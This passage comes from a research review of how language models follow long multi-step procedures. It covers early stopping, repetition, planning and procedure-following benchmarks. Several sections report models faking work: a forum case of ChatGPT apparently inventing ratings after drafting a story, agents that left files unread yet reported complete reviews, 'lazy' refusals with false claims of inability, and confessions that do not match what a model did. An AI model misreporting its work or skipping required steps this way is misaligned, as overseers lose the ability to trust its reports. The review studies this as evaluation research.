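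They report that models failed about half the tasks with up to 50 sections and every task with more. Some models stopped early, occasionally with a remark like "I hope these sections are helpful." Others wrote the first few sections and skipped to the last.

However, the results for 100 sections depended heavily on what the sections contained:

| Model | Average chapters written, out of 100 | Correct Python functions, out of 100 requested |
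|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.3 | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.7 | 48.6% |
| LongWriter-8B | 45.0 | 32.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 3.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B wrote nearly all of the functions but only a tenth of the chapters. This seems to conflict with the statement that every model failed above 50 sections, unless He and colleagues counted one missing function as a failure or meant only the prose tasks. A round of the keyword loop is probably more like a short function than a chapter, because it needs little text and always has the same form.

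He and colleagues also attached requirements to randomly chosen sections. A section had to start with a certain letter, contain a certain keyword, or keep to a certain theme. Most models did reasonably well with 5 to 50 sections. In documents of 500 sections, 100 of which carried requirements, no model satisfied more than 40. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B got fewer sections right at 500 than at 200.

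The keyword requirement resembles the inclusion rule, but a model can fail it without ignoring a keyword. If the model stops after section 200 of 500, it will miss about 60 of the 100 chosen sections because it never wrote them. A score of 40 could therefore result from early stopping, failure to follow the requirement, or both.

The models tested in the paper were all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and several small open models. The results are therefore weak evidence of what models could do by the end of 2026.

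### Do attention traces explain the failures?

He and colleagues show three failed outputs. In one, Qwen2.5-7B breaks off in the third chapter of a fantasy story and invents a question from a user who wants to know more about the story's creatures. Another output contains chapters 1 to 10 in order, then skips to chapter 40 and the closing marker. The last is normal for 18 chapters, loses its grammar over the next two, and in chapter 21 turns into an endless string of phrases like "greatly esteemed".

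He and colleagues label the first two outputs as responses to a prompt for a 40-day diary, which would mean the models also wrote the wrong kind of text. But both outputs open with the heading from the story prompt, so the examples may just be mislabeled.

He and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next one. For every token the model wrote, they averaged the attention to the prompt's requirements over all layers and attention heads. This average normally peaked at the start of each section. In a run by Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks came regularly for about 1,500 tokens, then the average fell almost to zero and the text became repetitive. In a run by Qwen2.5-7B, there was an unusually large peak at around token 750, just before the model skipped to the final section.

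He and colleagues call this evidence correlational and say that other mechanisms may contribute, such as a bias towards short texts in the training data. Another reason for caution is that the peaks occur where sections begin, so a model that no longer begins sections will show no peaks, whatever made it stop.

### Forcing the model to continue

He and colleagues then wrote a program, GLoBo, that changes the token probabilities as the model writes. It keeps track of the current section. Once that section reaches its target length, the program waits for the end of a sentence or line, then sharply raises the probability of the next section's heading. If no break comes within about 100 tokens, it raises that probability anyway. It also blocks the end-of-text token until the last section, along with stock phrases such as "I hope these".

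At temperature 0, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average output from 10.3 to 88 out of 100 sections, and from 445 to 15,651 words. In a separate test with 20 sections, GLoBo averaged only about 15, which is odd because the program should have prevented the output from ending early.

The improvement shows that Qwen2.5-7B could write far more chapters than it did by default. It doesn't show that fading attention made the model stop, since blocking the end-of-text token would lengthen the output whatever caused the early stopping. A similar program could print the number of each round in the keyword loop and prevent the model from stopping before the last one. The runs would then have the right length, but the program would do the counting, so the test would measure only whether the model follows the inclusion and selection rules.

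Random sampling does not cause the early stopping. Qwen2.5-7B without GLoBo still averaged only 14.2 of 50 sections at temperature 0, the setting that Zheng and colleagues used.

### Missing steps in arithmetic

Panda and colleagues found similar problems in a task that requires much less writing. Each of their 55,000 arithmetic procedures starts with two numbers, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. The model must show every step and put the final result between tags.

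Accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures, and missing answers explain part of this. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points, so missing answers can explain at most 25 of the 43 points that accuracy lost. That share fell by 61 points for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters but rose slightly for the small model Olmo-3-7B. When an output reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without a correct answer, Panda and colleagues ran the model again with the largest context it supported, so a tight output limit is unlikely to be the main cause.

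Panda and colleagues also counted the steps each model wrote out. The share of outputs with too few steps rose by about 25 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest procedures, and by 54 points for Qwen3-4B. Two small DeepSeek models also wrote too many steps more often. These counts come from a program that searches for labels like "Step 4", so they may omit steps that a model labelled differently.

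The thinking model gpt-oss-120b often answered immediately without listing any steps, yet it had the highest overall accuracy, at 60%. Three other models usually wrote all the steps and answered within the first 100 to 200 tokens, but then kept writing at length. In one printed example, Mistral-7B answered 12, worked through the steps correctly to get 8, and then gave 12 again as the final result. Across all the models, a correct answer almost never followed a wrong first one.

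Leaving out a round of the keyword loop is always an error because the sentences and keywords are the result, whereas a model can leave out the written steps in arithmetic and still get the right result.

### Refusals and unfinished texts

Some models don't attempt the whole task. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 10,800 writing tasks with length requirements of 16 to 8,192 words. Some outputs ended early, and in others the model refused to write the text or falsely claimed that it couldn't. Zhang and colleagues call these "lazy strategies", which became much more common above 4,096 words and appeared in more than 10% of outputs on average at 8,192 words.

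Models also missed the required length when they did try. Zhang and colleagues scored each output out of 100, deducting more for texts that were too short than for those that were too long. On tasks that required an exact length of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40, the score for a text 18% too short.

One possible reason is that models don't reliably track how much they have written. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to add a word count to their texts, the counts were often wrong. GLM-4-9B-Chat tended to report the number of words in the instruction, however much it had written. Thinking helped with short texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the text in its reasoning, counted the words and revised if necessary, but this still failed for long texts.

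A 25-round keyword run takes only a few hundred words, so refusals at 8,192 words are weak evidence about it. The counting problem is more relevant, although counting numbered rounds should be much easier than counting words.

### When the text repeats itself

Verbatim repetition breaks the keyword loop only if the model starts repeating the round numbers too, or never reaches the last one. The "Art is long" run repeats itself and still passes.

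The usual defence is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of every token already in the text. This is a poor choice for the keyword loop because the current keyword is always in the text, either in the prompt or in what the model has just generated. The penalty would therefore make the model less likely to use the word it is required to include.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested a more selective method called DRY. It looks for an earlier passage that matches the most recent tokens, and penalises the token that would extend the match:

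```
penalty = λ × β^(n - L)
```

Here n is the length of the match and L is the length at which the penalty begins. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and β sets how quickly it grows. The penalty is therefore small for a short match, but as the match lengthens it soon makes further repetition very unlikely. Matches don't continue across line breaks, colons and certain other marks, so the method mostly doesn't penalize repeated labels.

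In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY cut the share of tokens that extended a repeated passage of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. To check whether any similar disturbance would do the same, Weidmann and colleagues also tried a placebo that changed probabilities equally often but ignored the matches, which left the rate at 12.1%. DRY also roughly halved repetition in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and in gpt-oss-120b.

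Banning repeated phrases outright reduced the rate further, to 4.3%, but lowered the Llama model's scores by at least ten points on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. DRY caused no measurable loss on either, but it reduced repetition by about half even on prompts that called for some, such as requests for a refrain.

DRY would probably suit the keyword loop better than an ordinary repetition penalty, because reusing a single word doesn't extend a long match, but Weidmann and colleagues did not test the loop. DRY might change a phrase like "that can be", which appears in two sentences of the "art" run, but the rules don't require that phrase. A tester who used DRY would have to report it, since it could turn a run that never ends into one that passes.

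### Which explanations fit the keyword loop?

Output limits are the easiest explanation to check. Zhang and colleagues asked models for at least 32,768 words, or about their maximum output if that was lower. Most models fell short, but output limits held back only Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models. A 25-round keyword run is also far too short to reach any of these limits.

He and colleagues attribute early stopping to context overflow, in which the growing text pushes the prompt out of the model's context. But overflow can't explain one of their own Qwen2.5-7B runs, which stopped after three sections and 313 tokens, because the model's context holds about 128,000 tokens. If the sentences were as long as those in the "art" run, 313 tokens would cover well under 25 rounds, so a model can evidently stop too soon even in a text as short as a keyword run.

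A shortage of long texts in the training data is a better-supported explanation. LongWriter-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on long outputs, wrote 45 of 100 chapters, while the original wrote about four. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it scored 22 points higher than the original at 8,192 words. But it got only 33% of the Python functions right, compared with the original's 92%. Training data clearly affects how far a model continues, but the effect seems to depend on the kind of text. For the keyword loop, the relevant shortage would be of long numbered lists in which each item depends on the one before, rather than long texts in general.

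Rewards for brevity are a plausible cause, but none of these studies tested them directly. Ma and Liu suggest that human raters may have marked down long answers, which would teach models to finish early. In their test, GPT-4o also left out two of five requested topics in an answer about quantum mechanics. Endings like "I hope these sections are helpful" fit this explanation because they look like habits from conversational training. But Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model, so conversational training can't explain all refusals.

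The remaining explanation is that the model loses track of the instruction. Ma and Liu's conversation test is some evidence against simple forgetting. They gave models 12 facts or rules, followed by messages with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when they stopped the test after 142 turns, and a DeepSeek model did after 200. But GPT-4o often repeated the facts in its replies, so there was usually a recent copy in the text. In the keyword loop, only the prompt states the required number of rounds, and each new round moves it further back.

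A tester could separate some of these explanations by asking for 25 rounds with sentences of about 5, 15 or 40 words. If the model tended to stop after a similar number of words, whatever the number of rounds, the cause would probably be a bias toward short texts. If it stopped after a similar number of rounds each time, the cause would more likely be trouble counting or a habit learned from short lists. Running the same prompts on a base model and its chat-tuned version would show whether conversational training made early stopping more common.

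### Do numbered rounds help with counting?

Numbering the rounds probably helps a model keep count, because it gives the model a running total to read. A 3,000-word text contains no such total, which may be why models' word counts are so inaccurate.

But a model can number its output and still skip items. The output that jumped from chapter 10 to chapter 40 had a number on every chapter and ended on the right number. In the keyword loop, a model could likewise finish round 12, write "25." and add a sentence that correctly contains the keyword from round 12. Every sentence and keyword would pass, and only a count of the rounds or a check for gaps in the numbering would reveal that 12 rounds were missing.

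Skipping a single number has a similar effect. If a model goes from 7 to 9 and then counts correctly to 25, it will have written 24 rounds. Serval's ledger experiment suggests that the model will probably continue from the wrong number rather than correct the error.

Labels such as "Round 12 of 25" might work better than numbers alone, because they repeat the target as well as the count, much as GPT-4o repeated its 12 facts. A tester could compare three versions of the prompt: one with no numbers, one with plain numbers and one with the target in every label. If the model stopped on time more often when the labels included the target, its early stops would probably be due to losing track of the instruction. If plain numbers worked just as well, the distance back to the prompt would matter less.

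## Does the model carry out the loop or only write a record of it?

A run can pass every check even if the model never carried out the loop. The model could write all the sentences first and then look for words to label as keywords. Process fidelity is the degree to which the prescribed steps produced the result rather than just appearing in the record.

Faking a run in this way is easy. For example, adding the keywords "the", "the" and "boats" turns these three invented sentences into a valid three-round run from the word "river": "The river froze in January. Skaters crossed the ice after dark. In March the boats returned." Neighboring sentences in English often share a word, so a lot of ordinary prose would also pass. With small changes to the draft, a model could make the shared words nouns.

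In a genuine run, each sentence depends on the keyword chosen before it, so a different keyword in round 2 would have led to a different sentence in round 3. A fake run can produce identical text, but its sentences exist before the keywords are chosen, and each keyword only labels a word that two consecutive sentences share.

How far a model can depart from the loop depends on whether it can write text that the tester doesn't see. Text-Davinci-003 couldn't write hidden text. When it began its third sentence, "sculpture" was already in its input and no draft of the sentence existed. At most, it could have chosen "sculpture" before or while writing the second sentence. A thinking model can draft the whole run in its reasoning, and a model with tools can write a script that assembles the record.

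### Can a model choose the keyword before it writes the sentence?

Most research on this question uses rhyme, because a rhyming line has to end on a suitable word. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before Haiku had written the second. When they suppressed it, Haiku could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had influenced more than the last word.

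That study used a few examples from one closed model. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For a pair of rhymes such as "sing" and "light", they averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines with each rhyme and took the difference. Adding this difference at a single token at the end of a new line usually switched the rhyme of the next line. In one example, Gemma2 9B's next line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

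Other work suggests that this planning is often shallow. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from the activity of larger models at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes often, in up to 63% of its lines. The others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line. A model can therefore hold information about a future word without using it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also reports that models often identify a rhyme in advance, but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

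A model has less need to plan in the keyword loop than in a rhyme, since any word in the sentence can be the next keyword. Ma and Rui could not predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary prose any better from a model's internal activity than from word frequencies. Text-Davinci-003 may therefore have begun a sentence without having selected a keyword. Even if a model selects "mediums" early and writes toward it, this departs only slightly from the loop, because the model still has to build the next sentence around "mediums".

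### A story with made-up ratings

Writing the whole text first is a more serious departure from the loop. In a 2026 forum post, a user described trying to make ChatGPT 5.6 write a story one word at a time. For each word, the model had to think of two candidates and give each two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how much it sounded like Robert E. Howard, the creator of Conan, and one for how much it sounded like Edgar Allan Poe. It had to keep the candidate with the higher total, log every choice, and continue for at least 400 words.

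The user concluded that ChatGPT had written the story first and made up the ratings afterward. The main evidence was that the ratings were absurd. "Teaspoons" scored 93 for Howard, who wrote about barbarians and broadswords, while "relics" scored 43. The fragment "RON'S—HE", also a candidate, scored 65 for Howard and 95 for Poe. The user also reported that the model sometimes took words from a ready-made pool, and that it could fail in the same way even after being warned about it.

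Absurd ratings show that the model wasn't judging the words with any care, but they don't prove that the story came first. The fragment "RON'S—HE" is better evidence of that, because a model looking for two words to fill a gap would be unlikely to produce it, while a script that splits a finished text into words could easily leave two of them joined by a dash.

Several people replied with possible solutions. One, thinking 1,600 ratings were too many for one response, had Claude Opus 5 work in batches of 25 words and got detailed reasoning about every word. Another told the model to use a separate agent (another copy of a model with its own instructions and context) for each step. This seemed to work, but the model still handled the words in batches, so the commenter couldn't confirm that it had chosen them one by one. A third got a log of 400 choices from Claude Fable 5 in a single attempt.

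These reports are anecdotes. Nobody ran the same prompt many times and counted the failures, and people whose attempts failed had less reason to reply. The task they describe also encourages faking more than the keyword loop does, because its 1,600 ratings are extra work that doesn't show in the story. A 25-round run of the keyword loop needs only 25 new keywords, and nearly all of them go straight into the next sentence, so carrying out the loop takes hardly more effort than faking it.

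### Can a model report whether it followed the steps?

The commenter who used batches also asked Opus 5 whether it had followed the instructions. It replied that it hadn't, and that it had picked each word first and then added a rival that would score worse. The commenter didn't believe this, because the model's output during the task had included repeated complaints that the procedure was choosing poor words, and low Poe scores had kept "sword" out of a story in the style of Howard.

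Models sometimes confess to things without good reason. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20% of the questions about them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Each trait had only 40 questions, and some of the confessions could have been accurate, since an ordinary model may well invent citations now and then. But the difference between the models suggests that some confess much more readily than others, regardless of what they have done.

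There is much more evidence of models claiming work they have not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including versions of Claude 5 and GPT-5.6, tasks that required reviewing every file in a collection, and compared each final report with a log of what the model had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread, even though reading a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

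Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behavior, so the rates probably don't apply to a short word game. Their results do give some reason to doubt that using separate agents solves the problem. When they required six of the models to delegate part of the work, the models covered more files, but 83 to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

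Readers may not be able to tell from the text either. In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), nine people judged whether models had followed instructions about how to do a task, using only the models' written output. The majority recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Language models that judged the same sessions were right 40 to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. Shin argues from information theory that text alone can't reliably reveal what a model did. This is true if two procedures produce exactly the same text, but a fake sometimes leaves traces, as "RON'S—HE" did.

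Shin also reports that six models never read files one at a time under the default prompt, even though Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do so in all ten of its sessions. But the default wording was only "check these files". When the prompt banned reading in batches, Claude Sonnet 4 complied fully and GPT-4o did not comply at all. An explicit instruction to finish each round before starting the next might therefore help with some models.

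### Does a model do what it has just decided?

A decision that a model states during a task may be more reliable than the account it gives afterward. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compares models' reasoning, stated decisions and actions in poker. When the models wrote their decision on a labeled line, it differed from their move in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

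When Wang instead used a program to find the decision in free text, the mismatch appeared to be 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program often extracted a move the model had mentioned but not chosen. The keyword loop avoids this problem if each new keyword has its own line, because the keyword is then an explicit decision.

The models were less reliable at turning their reasoning into a decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the chance it needed to justify staying in at 0.167. It wrote down the rule to raise the bet if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05, but then matched the bet instead, on the grounds that its hand was marginal. Misapplied rules made up 33% of Haiku's classifiable errors, compared with 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

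Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of these mistakes, which suggests that trouble comparing numbers did not cause them. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the mistakes from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. A similar instruction might help with the keyword loop if a model restates the selection rule correctly but then chooses "deep snow" because it sounds better than "snow".

Even perfect agreement between reasoning and decision wouldn't prove that the reasoning came first. A model could choose a move and then write numbers that support it, much as ChatGPT apparently did with its story. Wang's comparison can't detect this, because it only tests whether the statements are consistent.

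### Releasing the steps one at a time

A model has less opportunity to skip ahead if it receives each step only after reporting on the last one. Schabert and Peters (2026) tested this in *One Step at a Time* with four open models on written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods. The procedures require the model to use particular tools, and a log records which ones it used. The models received either the whole procedure at the start or one step at a time from a server.

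Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials. They counted a model as following the procedure if it used at least half of the expected tools.

| Measure, range across the four models | Whole procedure at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that followed the procedure | 76–95% | 95–99% |
| Trials with a correct answer that had skipped the procedure | 2.1–4.5% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Correct answers on the "know your business" task that had skipped it | 31–49% | 0–8% |

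The "know your business" task, which involves verifying companies, shows that accuracy can be misleading. With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 answered 73 of 90 cases correctly, but it skipped the procedure in 36 of those 73. When it received one step at a time, it answered only 35 cases correctly, and it followed the procedure in all of them. Accuracy fell by about half, but the number of correct answers reached by following the procedure only fell from 37 to 35.

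Across all the tasks, releasing the steps separately affected accuracy differently depending on the model. Ministral 3 8B, the smallest, gave correct answers that followed the procedure in 67.5% of trials, up from 61.0%. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of overall accuracy. Releasing the steps separately also cost two to three times as much.

The improvement in adherence depends on the threshold. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half of them, the share of trials that followed the procedure fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They consider the stricter measure unreliable for these tasks because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each case really needs. Neither measure checks the order of the steps or whether the model used the results. Part of the improvement is also built into the method, since the server withholds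 each step until the model reports that it has finished the previous one.

If a program requested the rounds of a keyword run one at a time, the model would have to commit to each keyword before writing the next visible sentence. But a thinking model that knew the rules could still draft all 25 rounds in its reasoning during the first turn and then output one per turn.

### Replacing a keyword midway

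A tester can check whether the keyword determines the next sentence by changing the keyword. Suppose the model ends round 2 of the "art" run by choosing "sculpture". The tester replaces this with "photography", which is also in the second sentence, and lets the model continue. If the next sentence uses "photography", the model is following the printed keyword. If it is still about sculpture, the model may be following a draft.

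*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which 12 models wrote an intermediate result and then gave an answer that follows from it by a fixed rule. In one task, a model marked the items on a grading checklist as true or false and then worked out the score. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the score again.

The models often failed to update their answers when an intermediate result was edited. On three of the four datasets, requiring answers to match the edited result as well as the original lowered the share of consistent cases by 18 to 23 percentage points. Qwen3-235B did especially badly at tracing a short computer program. Its answers agreed with its own traces 74% of the time but with the edited traces only 17% of the time, probably because it could work out the result directly from the program. The problem largely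 disappeared when an external tool derived the answers from the intermediate results.

In the keyword loop, only the keyword determines what the next sentence must contain, so a model without a hidden draft has nothing else to work from. Such a model should follow a replaced keyword more readily than these models followed edited results, but nobody has published a test of this.

A run about art might mention photography by coincidence, so the tester would also need to continue the original run to see how often the word appears without the replacement. With a thinking model, the software also has to keep the earlier reasoning in the context. If it deletes that reasoning, any hidden draft disappears too, and the model will probably follow the new keyword because it has nothing else to follow. That result would show that the model can carry out the loop, but not that it did so in the original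 run.

In a stricter version, a program would choose every keyword at random from the sentence the model had just written. If each sentence had twelve different words, a five-round run could take 12⁴ = 20,736 different paths, so a draft prepared in advance would be almost useless. But the model would no longer have to follow the selection rule. Replacing the keyword in only a few randomly chosen rounds would keep that rule in the test and still catch a model that was copying from a draft.

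If the model is open, a tester could also investigate when it selects a keyword. Following Ma and Rui's approach, the tester would try to predict the next keyword from the model's internal activity at the start of the sentence. If the predictions were accurate, the tester could replace this activity with activity from another run and see whether the keyword changed.

### When does it matter how the model produced a correct run?

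Someone who only wants 25 sentences linked by keywords has little reason to care how the model wrote them. Whether it followed the steps matters more when those steps are supposed to do something that the output doesn't show. A model that approves a company without running the required checks may still be right, but it could miss a problem with the next one. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, runs falsely reported as complete missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs in which every file was opened.

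*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for good outcomes that hide violations of the procedure, and scores compliance separately from the outcome. *DialFork* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations, where every reply can be plausible even if the model has not followed the procedure.

The process also matters when it is meant to change the result. The forum user hoped that choosing one word at a time would lead to unusual prose, and a story drafted in the normal way doesn't provide that, even with a detailed log. Someone might also use the keyword loop to drift away from the starting topic. A text drafted as a whole would probably keep to one subject, even if every sentence shared a keyword with the next. If the aim is to test whether a model can execute a procedure, a fake run that passes gives the wrong result.

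Following the procedure can also make the outcome worse if the procedure is faulty. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse task from their main results because its barcode tool judged matches by whether the order number was even, which contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% when it had the whole procedure and ignored the tool, but 45% when it went through the steps one at a time. The records of those steps revealed the fault.

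## What does a pass or a failure say about a model?

GPT-4 passed every case of the original test, at up to 25 rounds, so a stronger model could only match its score. There are no known published scores on the keyword loop for models from 2025 or 2026, although results on such a small task could easily be in another paper's appendix. Most current models would probably pass all or nearly all of the 100 cases.

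Models with scores that close to the maximum can still differ greatly in how often they make errors. Suppose one model follows both rules in 99.8% of rounds and another in 99.98%, a tenth as many errors. On the original cases they would pass about 97 and 99.7 on average, and a tester couldn't tell whether a gap that small was due to chance. So the test can't rank good models, but it can still detect a serious problem. A current model that passed only 58 cases would clearly have one.

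### What does the score measure?

The loop's main attraction is that it requires almost no knowledge or arithmetic. On tasks that require more, a model can follow the instructions and still get the wrong answer. GPT-4 got all 40 cases wrong on four numerical algorithms, but Zheng and colleagues found that it had followed the instructions step by step and produced well-formatted answers. In least squares regression, which fits a line to data, it guessed a number that it couldn't calculate in a few tokens, then continued as if the guess were correct. Scoring only the final answers would count this as complete failure.

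However, GPT-4's perfect score on the 26 textbook algorithms depended on prompts that described them in detailed English. When the prompts contained Python code instead, it solved only 65.4% of cases. The English versions specified exactly which step came next, whereas GPT-4 had to work this out from the code. The keyword-loop prompt is also very explicit, so a pass is little evidence of how well a model handles a procedure that it has to interpret first.

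Familiarity is another problem. NVIDIA lists scores for several models on IFEval, the 2023 benchmark of checkable instructions, and on IFBench, which adds kinds of instruction that earlier tests did not include:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 |

The three models are within four points of each other on the older test but 17 points apart on the newer one, so a high score on familiar instructions evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on new ones.

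The keyword loop's starting words have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Zheng and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain their algorithm results because they generated the inputs at random. That argument doesn't apply to the keyword loop, which has only 20 fixed starting words, but using new words would solve the problem.

Loose scoring also makes a pass less meaningful. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trivial strategy scored 17.55 on IFEval because it happened to satisfy some of the formatting rules. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored only slightly higher, at 19.72. The keyword loop is even easier to exploit, as the "Art is long" run shows.

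### Does a failure show a lack of ability?

A model may fail because its training data contained few requests with several steps. In Hu, Yu and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions* (2024), models had to repeat a question and then answer it. A version of Llama 3 8B tuned on Alpaca, a public collection of mostly single instructions, attempted both steps in 27% of cases. After the researchers rewrote the collection to include chains of instructions, a model tuned on it attempted both in 95%. Both versions of the collection had the same number of examples, so the base model could learn to do this with fairly modest changes.

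The same training raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 17.7% to 34.5%, but most of that improvement probably came from richer training data, not from learning to follow a sequence. Another rewrite of Alpaca, which made the instructions more complex without chaining them, raised the mathematics score to 32.9%. Yet the model trained on those instructions scored 37.1 on Hu and colleagues' test of chained requests, compared with 46.3 for the model trained on ordinary Alpaca and 50.3 for the one trained on chains.

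Nobody has compared keyword-loop scores with performance on other tasks across a large number of models. Until someone does, it is safest to treat a failure as evidence only about that kind of prompt.

### Tests in which each step depends on the last

*The SIFo Benchmark* has 800 test cases, each with two to six instructions. As in the keyword loop, each step depends on the result of an earlier one. Its four tasks are editing a text, answering questions about a text and revising it, solving mathematics problems in stages, and applying security rules. In the security task, the model must carry out a command only if the user has the right password or permission, a kind of branching that the keyword loop lacks.

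| Task, share of cases with the last instruction right | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 42.5% | 34.0% | 18.0% |
| Questions and revisions | 37.5% | 43.5% | 39.0% |
| Mathematics | 91.5% | 92.5% | 87.0% |
| Security rules | 77.0% | 82.0% | 72.5% |

Text editing is the closest task to the keyword loop, since it involves inserting, replacing and deleting words. GPT-4 failed more than half of the editing cases, although none had more than six steps. These results are for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while Zheng and colleagues tested the March version, but the tasks also differ. Each edit has one correct result, and a mistake carries over into the next version of the text, whereas the keyword loop lets the model choose easy words.

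The benchmark checks only the last instruction. The text-editing results contradict its reason for doing so, which is that a model can't get the last instruction right without following the earlier ones. Llama 3 70B passed 18% of the cases, and every case had at least three instructions. If it had followed every instruction in the cases it passed, it would have averaged at least 0.54 instructions before its first error across all cases. The reported average is 0.40, so either some cases passed despite an earlier error or the program failed to read some of the earlier answers. Checking only the last round would be even worse in the keyword loop, because a model can recover completely from a bad round.

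These scores are from 2024, and newer ones are hard to find. LLM Stats' *SIFO* page lists a score of 77.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, whereas Claude 3 Opus averaged 63% across the four tasks. However, the site expands the name as "Simple Instruction Following", so this may be a different test.

Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues (2024), in *PROCBENCH*, tested seven models on 23 kinds of procedure with 2 to 25 steps, almost the same range of lengths as the keyword loop. A typical problem gives the model the string "hchouumkd" and tells it to delete c, u, h, k, d, o, h and m in that order, reporting the string after each deletion. The answer is "u". There are 5,520 problems, and each comes with a full list of correct intermediate states. Fujisawa and colleagues use these to calculate the prefix score, under the name prefix accuracy, along with the share of answers in which every state is correct:

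| Model | 2–6 steps | 7–16 steps | 17–25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 65.6% | 56.3% | 33.3% |
| o1-mini | 72.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 28.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 22.1% | 11.5% |

All four models are newer than the version of GPT-4 that passed every keyword run, yet they failed many problems with six steps or fewer. So a procedure's difficulty can't depend only on its number of steps. Many of the problems involve moving or deleting single letters, which is probably difficult for models that read text in larger pieces.

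The scores also don't fit a constant chance of error per step. If GPT-4o's 39.6% on the short problems came from a constant accuracy of about 78% per step, it would have solved fewer than 1% of the longest problems, but it solved 20.4%. The most likely explanation is that it handled some kinds of procedure well at any length and misread others from the start. Some of the failures on short problems could also be scoring errors, because GPT-4o converted every model's answer into a standard format before a program checked it.

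ProcBench adds a record of where each run first goes wrong on tasks with a single correct path. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) similarly tests whether models execute the steps of simple programs correctly. There are no known ProcBench scores for current models, so we can't tell from the 2024 results how hard the benchmark still is.

### Rules inside rules

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests nested instructions instead of sequential ones. In its 600 prompts, some rules apply only to part of the response. One prompt asks for a news brief with a headline and a list of three points. The headline must contain "report" and "policy" in at most 60 characters, and each point can have at most 15 words. A program finds each part and checks only the rules that apply to it, much as a keyword checker should look for each keyword in its own sentence.

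| Model, share of prompts with every rule followed | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

Mao and Chen conclude that accuracy drops sharply as nesting gets deeper, but the deeper prompts also contain more rules. Judging from the averages in their results, prompts with three levels of nesting had about six times as many rules as prompts with none. If only the number of rules mattered, that increase would lower GPT-5.5's score from 87% to about 42%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 79% to 24%. The measured scores were 35% and 23%.

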